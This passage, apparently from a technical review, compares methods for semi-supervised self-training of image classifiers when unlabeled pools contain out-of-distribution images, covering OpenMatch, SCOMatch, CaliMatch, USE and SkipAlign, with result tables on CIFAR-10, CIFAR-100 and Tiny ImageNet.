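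Augustin and Hein also varied the targets for unselected images while keeping the same first teacher, a ResNet50 with an error of 3.19% on CIFAR-10 and 20.02% on CIFAR-100. The table gives the test error in percent after each of the three rounds.

| Target for unselected images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Damped soft label | 2.15, 2.01, 1.88 | 15.91, 15.38, 14.86 |
| Undamped soft label | 2.18, 2.22, 2.40 | 16.13, 15.31, 15.58 |
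| Uniform | 2.52, 2.83, 2.73 | 18.27, 17.64, 17.77 |

Uniform targets gave the highest error, although on CIFAR-10 they also gave the highest final AUROC, 99.03%. Separating ID from OOD images is therefore not enough for good accuracy. Augustin and Hein offer two explanations for the high error. Some unselected images belong to a known class, so a uniform target is wrong for them. An unrelated image may also share features with a class, and the network could still learn something from a soft label for it.

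With undamped labels, the error on CIFAR-10 rose slightly after the first round, as expected if confidence in OOD images persists. But the rise was only 22 extra mistakes on 10,000 test images, measured in single runs. Even this version finished with an error of 2.40%, compared with 3.54% for ordinary self-training. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from something all three versions share, either the first teacher or the use of the whole pool in training. Using an ordinary first teacher followed by damped labels would help separate these two effects, but Augustin and Hein did not test this.

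Repetition itself isn't the culprit, because three rounds of this scheme gave a lower error than a single round with the full final quota.

### What the scheme requires

The scheme needs two held-out sets, one of known classes and one of images known to show none of them. For CIFAR-10, Augustin and Hein used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set and removed its buses and pickup trucks, which a classifier could reasonably call cars or trucks. For CIFAR-100, they used CIFAR-10 without cars and trucks. A developer with a new pool would have to build an OOD set like these and check it by hand.

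The OOD set should also resemble the unlabeled pool. The resemblance here was unusually close because both CIFAR datasets come from the same web collection as the unlabeled images. If a developer used only images of house numbers as the OOD set, the threshold might be far too lenient to exclude wolves.

Very strict thresholds depend on very few images. The ID validation set for CIFAR-10 has 2,000 images, or about 200 per class. One mistake in a class lowers precision to about 99.5%, so a target of 99.8% allows none, and the threshold for each class is just above its most confident mistake. The OOD threshold is only a little more stable, since it depends on 20 images (0.2% of 10,000).

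The classifiers' AUROC of about 99% probably also overstates somewhat how well the scheme works. The teacher is trained to give low confidence on 79 million images that cover tens of thousands of nouns, and this pool probably contained many pictures similar to the OOD test images, which include flowers, food and the objects in CIFAR-100.

### An extra class for everything else

Adding a class for "none of these" supplies the missing option more directly. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained a classifier with the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh for other images. They used its scores to pick 50,000 images per class from the same web collection that Augustin and Hein used. Ordinary self-training on these 500,000 images raised accuracy by 0.4 points, to 96.4%.

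Augustin and Hein trained their own ResNet50 on this selection. This allows a comparison with their second round of ordinary self-training, which also used up to 50,000 images per class and a network with fresh weights.

| Training images | Test error | OOD-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 3.89% | 92.74% |
| Plus 50,000 per class, ordinary selection (round 2) | 3.20% | 83.73% |
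| Plus 50,000 per class, selected with the extra class | 3.18% | 94.34% |

The errors are nearly the same, but AUROC fell by nine points with one selection and rose slightly with the other. This is some of the best evidence that the hidden damage comes from which images are selected, since neither the number of pseudo-labeled images nor their use in training can explain it. The comparison is imperfect because the labels also came from different models.

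The extra class was trained on labeled images from the web collection, chosen to be unrelated to CIFAR-10. Ordinary self-training has no such examples. The method also filled the same quota for every class, and Augustin and Hein found unrelated images in the selections for deer and frogs, which are rare in the pool. An extra class can't supply the missing images when the pool has too few to fill a quota.

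Carmon and colleagues mainly studied adversarial robustness, meaning correct answers on images that someone has slightly altered to cause mistakes. In a simple mathematical model, they show that self-training still works when some of the data are irrelevant, but it needs more data. If a share $\alpha$ of the pool is relevant, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$, so the total pool must grow by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. The pool must be four times as large if half of it is relevant, and 10,000 times as large if only 1% is.

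In the experiments, robustness still improved noticeably when half of the added images were random ones from the web collection. However, the irrelevant data in the mathematical model are pure noise, so their labels are equally likely to push the classifier either way, and the errors average out. When thousands of portraits all get the label "dog", the errors push the classifier in the same direction and don't average out.

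### One detector per class

OpenMatch avoids the need for labeled OOD images. Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021), in *OpenMatch*, add a separate yes-or-no detector for each known class to FixMatch. Let $q_j(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $j$ according to that class's detector. For a labeled image of class $y$, the detectors minimize

$$-\log q_y(x)-\min_{j\neq y}\log\big(1-q_j(x)\big)$$

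The first term raises the correct detector's score, and the second lowers the highest score among the other detectors. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to sum to one, so every detector can reject a teapot. OpenMatch trains on a pseudo-label only if the predicted class's detector gives a score of at least 0.5 and the classifier's confidence also passes FixMatch's threshold.

A classifier without a reject option must assign a teapot to some class, but adding the option doesn't help much until the network's features also separate known classes from OOD images. The "cat" detector in OpenMatch learns from cats, dogs and horses, which doesn't specifically train it to reject teapots. OpenMatch therefore adds a loss that trains the detectors to give similar outputs for two random crops of the same unlabeled image, without rounding those outputs to yes or no. Saito and colleagues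 tested the detectors with the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 as known and the vehicles as OOD, using 400 labels per class and no pseudo-labels. AUROC was 75.8% without the extra loss and 96.8% with it. A detector trained on labeled images alone reached 76.8%.

With 100 labels per class, the full OpenMatch method had an error of 7.1%, compared with 29.8% for FixMatch and 30.5% for the supervised baseline. FixMatch also had a lower AUROC than the baseline, 60.4% against 64.7%, so training on the unlabeled pool made its OOD detection worse.

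The gap in accuracy may say more about that version of FixMatch than about OOD images. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *SCOMatch*, report results for the same six animal classes with fewer labels:

| Method | Accuracy, 25 labels per class | Accuracy, 50 labels per class | AUROC, 25 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 91.9% | 91.3% | 37.4% |
| OpenMatch | 54.9% | 91.3% | 62.5% |
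| IOMatch | 93.0% | 93.3% | 53.5% |
| SCOMatch | 94.1% | 94.0% | 99.9% |

Here FixMatch was about 92% accurate with a quarter of the labels. Saito and colleagues had shortened its training and used smaller batches of unlabeled images to save computing time, which may account for some of the difference.

The FixMatch row also shows damage that isn't apparent from the accuracy. An AUROC of 37.4% is well below chance, so the model usually scored vehicles as more like the known classes than it did animals. SCOMatch removed almost all of this confusion but gained only about two points of accuracy.

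### When labels are scarce

OpenMatch collapsed in the 25-label column and also in an independent test. In the enlarged-pool experiment by He and colleagues, with 20 labels for each of five known classes, its accuracy fell from 71.3% with a clean pool to 47.3% with all 25,000 OOD images. Although OpenMatch was built to resist OOD images, it ended about 14 points below the supervised baseline (61.7%), which was trained without the pool.

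UASD, another method in that test, stayed at 61.8% throughout. It averages the network's predictions over training into soft targets and discards low-confidence images. But even with a clean pool, it did no better than the baseline. OOD images did not hurt it because it learned almost nothing from any unlabeled image, as was also true of plain pseudo-labeling on CIFAR-100.

Wang and colleagues blame this kind of failure on too much trust in a few labels. The detectors learn the boundary around a class from 20 or 25 images that may not be typical of it. Further training on the pool then starts from that boundary and can't correct it. If so, a detector is a weak check on the classifier, because both learn from the same small sample and probably make similar mistakes.

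SCOMatch's remedy is to give OOD images their own class from the start. In each training step, it takes the unlabeled image in the batch with the lowest probability for any known class and adds it to a queue as an example of "none". The queue holds eight images per known class, and each new image replaces the oldest, so mistakes don't stay long. The classifier trains on the queued images as if a person had labeled them. The queue held many ID images at first, but soon held mostly OOD images.

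IOMatch also has an extra class, but it uses one-vs-all detectors to decide which images belong there. Wang and colleagues point out that those detectors still depend on the few labeled ID images.

On Tiny ImageNet with 30% OOD images, SCOMatch reached 54.2%, 13.4 points above the best rival. That lead disappeared in tests by Bae and colleagues on the same dataset and share of OOD images, where SCOMatch scored 44.1% and plain FixMatch 46.1%. The two tests used different training settings, so neither result is necessarily wrong, but a gain that disappears under new settings is poor evidence about the cause.

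In 2026, Choi, Park and colleagues argued in *Let the Void Be Void* that one class for all OOD images overfits to the kinds in the pool. They tested SCOMatch on the same six animal classes with 25 labels each, and its AUROC averaged 72.0% over the vehicles and several datasets outside the pool, compared with the 99.9% that Wang and colleagues measured on vehicles alone. This overfitting matters less over repeated rounds on a fixed pool, since the teacher is given the same images again, but more if a developer adds new web images between rounds.

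### Calibration

Bae and colleagues test whether overconfidence is the cause. Their method, CaliMatch, calibrates both the classifier and the one-vs-all detectors of OpenMatch. It sorts validation images into bands by confidence and measures the accuracy in each band. If the model is 80% accurate in a band, a labeled training image in that band gets a target of 0.8 for its true class instead of 1. CaliMatch also learns one temperature for the classifier and another for the detectors.

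To decide whether an image belongs to a known class, CaliMatch combines the two sets of probabilities:

$$s(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)\,q_k(x)$$

CaliMatch accepts the image if $s$ is above 0.5 and the classifier's confidence is above 0.95. Suppose the detector for "cat" gives the teapot 0.2 and the other two give it 0.1. With the classifier's confidence of 0.954 for "cat", $s$ is about 0.195, so CaliMatch rejects the teapot, because high classifier confidence can't make up for low detector scores.

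The results below are for CIFAR-100 with 60% OOD images. Calibration error is the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy, and F1 measures how well each method detects OOD images.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | F1 for OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMatch | 65.7% | 0.256 | 0.696 |
| CaliMatch without classifier calibration | 66.2% | 0.223 | 0.693 |
| CaliMatch without detector calibration | 67.0% | 0.033 | 0.709 |
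| CaliMatch | 68.6% | 0.025 | 0.687 |

Calibration error fell by a factor of ten and accuracy rose by about three points, but OOD detection did not improve. On this dataset, much of the accuracy gain probably came from better pseudo-labels for ID images. Better filtering may also have contributed, since Bae and colleagues report that CaliMatch had the smallest share of OOD images among its confident predictions. F1 uses a cutoff of 0.5, so it can miss changes at the confident end of the range, where self-training selects its images.

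This outcome is what one would expect, since CaliMatch calibrates only on images of known classes.

### Filtering the pool before training

If OOD images in the pool cause the harm, removing them before training should prevent it. USE, a method by Chen and colleagues, trains a preliminary model on the labeled images and computes the entropy of its predictions on the pool. It then compares the distribution of these entropies with a flat line, which represents a pool with no structure. With 100 classes, the line has a height of $1/\log 100$, or about 0.217. Images of known classes form a peak at low entropy. USE sets its cutoff where the curve first drops to the flat line and discards every image with higher entropy.

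The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, when house numbers are the OOD images.

| Method | No OOD images | 80% OOD images | Average over six ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 67.5% | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| FixMatch with USE | 66.6% | 66.2% | 66.9% |
| MixMatch | 63.4% | 49.1% | 54.3% |
| MixMatch with USE | 66.2% | 65.4% | 66.0% |

MixMatch has no confidence threshold, and the filter improved its results by 16 points at 80% contamination, compared with under three points in a clean pool. Most of the benefit at 80% contamination therefore came from removing images of house numbers.

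The filter slightly hurt FixMatch. FixMatch's own threshold already rejects most house numbers, and the entropy filter probably also discards ID images that would have become useful once the model improved. Chen and colleagues also attribute the lack of benefit to the threshold. Surprisingly, unfiltered FixMatch did best with 80% house numbers in the pool. That may be chance, since results vary by a point or more between ratios, but it doesn't suggest that these images hurt.

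With near-OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, the filter raised FixMatch's average accuracy slightly, from 65.7% to 67.0%. With 1,000 labels, the average rose more, from 82.7% to 84.5%. But part of that gain came from the pool without any OOD images, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 85.4%. Unfiltered FixMatch scored 84.9% when a fifth of the pool was OOD, so its 79.4% on the clean pool was probably a poor run. Without the clean pool, the average gain would be much smaller.

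### Learning from OOD images without naming them

*Robust Semi-supervised Learning by Wisely Leveraging Open-set Data* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) argues that some OOD images can help training, whereas every filter treats them as useless at best. The paper divides the pool into "friendly" and "unfriendly" images. An image is friendly if training on it would change the network in much the same way as training on the labeled images. To find the friendly ones, the method compares the gradient of the loss on each unlabeled image with the average gradient on the labeled images and keeps those where the two are close.

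In their supporting example on Tiny ImageNet with 120 known classes, OpenMatch did better with the whole pool than a model trained only on labeled images, and better still with a friendly subset. This doesn't prove that OOD images helped, because the pool also contains unlabeled images of known classes, which could account for the whole gain.

Saito and colleagues have stronger evidence from testing the animal classifiers with 100 labels per class on four sources of OOD images that were not in the pool, including house numbers and CIFAR-100.

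| Training | Average AUROC on new OOD images |
|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 80.8% |
| FixMatch on the pool | 73.9% |
| OpenMatch on the pool | 95.0% |
| All animal images, with human labels | 91.6% |

The same pool of animal and vehicle images made OOD detection seven points worse with FixMatch and 14 points better with OpenMatch. OpenMatch also beat a network trained with human labels for every animal image but on no vehicle images. The vehicle images were therefore useful for training, and the damage came from FixMatch labeling them as animals.

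Choi and colleagues build their method, SkipAlign, on this idea. It represents every known class by a prototype $\mu_j$, an average of the features of its images. An unlabeled image with features $z$ and predicted class $\hat k$ has the loss

$$-\Phi\,\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z,\mu_{\hat k})}{T}+\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z,\mu_j)}{T}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two directions agree and $T$ is a constant. $\Phi$ is 1 if both the classifier and a one-vs-all detector are confident in the class, and 0 otherwise. For an accepted image, the loss pulls the features towards the prototype of its class. For any other image only the second term remains, which pushes the features gently away from all prototypes, and most strongly from the nearest. A rejected teapot becomes less catlike without having to join a class of "other things".

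With 80 known classes from CIFAR-100 and 25 labels per class, SkipAlign was 67.2% accurate, compared with 64.5% for the best of four other methods. Its AUROC, averaged over OOD images from inside and outside the pool, was 80.1%, compared with 75.7%. On the CIFAR-10 animals, SkipAlign again had the highest AUROC, but IOMatch was more accurate by about one percentage point.

Damped labels and SkipAlign both train on images that fail the selection test, and use them only to reduce the resemblance to known classes. The bird experiments also suggest that the harm depends on how the images are used, since photographs of other species hurt FixMatch but helped when Su and colleagues used them for pre-training without labels.

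### Pre-trained models

The lemma and the detectors are all meant to build features that separate known from unknown images. A network pre-trained on a large, varied collection may already have such features. Saito and colleagues write that a network pre-trained on ImageNet separates the two groups well even before further training, and they trained from scratch partly because that is harder.

The USE experiments give an idea of how much of the problem remains after pre-training, because their vision transformers were probably pre-trained. The table uses near-OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, with no filter. The supervised baseline is 64.7%.

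| Method | No OOD images | 50% OOD | 80% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 67.5% | 66.9% | 64.0% |
| FlexMatch | 70.8% | 70.3% | 67.0% |
| UDA | 71.3% | 69.5% | 66.1% |

When half the pool was OOD, these methods lost less than two points. When He and colleagues trained networks from scratch with 50 known CIFAR-100 classes, FlexMatch lost almost 13 points at a similar ratio, although it had ten times as many labels per class. The OOD images came from different sources, but a difference this large suggests that pre-training removes much of the harm.

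At 80%, more of the harm returns. UDA gained 6.6 points from the clean pool but only 1.4 here. FlexMatch lost over half of its gain, and FixMatch fell slightly below the supervised baseline. These losses are much smaller than the collapses of networks trained from scratch, but they remove most of the benefit of using the pool.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of pre-training. If the transformers were pre-trained on ImageNet, as many are, their training data already included the Tiny ImageNet classes with correct labels. Objects from classes absent from the pre-training data would probably be harder to separate from in-distribution images.

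Pre-training doesn't change the base rate either. The pre-trained networks that Pearce and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of 99.0%. If the scores of ID and OOD images follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 90% of ID images at that AUROC also accepts about 2.2% of OOD images. The selected images would be 98% ID if the pool were evenly mixed, but only about 29% ID if 1% of the pool were ID.

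A vision-language model, which learns to match images with text, could act as a separate filter. It could compare each photograph with the names of the known classes and with thousands of other words, so that a photograph of a teapot could match "teapot" instead of "cat". The filter would still make mistakes, but because it would stay the same from round to round, it would avoid the problem in ordinary self-training, where the filter learns from the student's mistakes.

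None of these experiments shows whether a pre-trained teacher would resist the decay over several rounds. Su and colleagues came closest with their five rounds started from the iNaturalist network, but they didn't measure OOD detection. A better test would repeat the three rounds on web images with a pre-trained first teacher and measure AUROC after each round.
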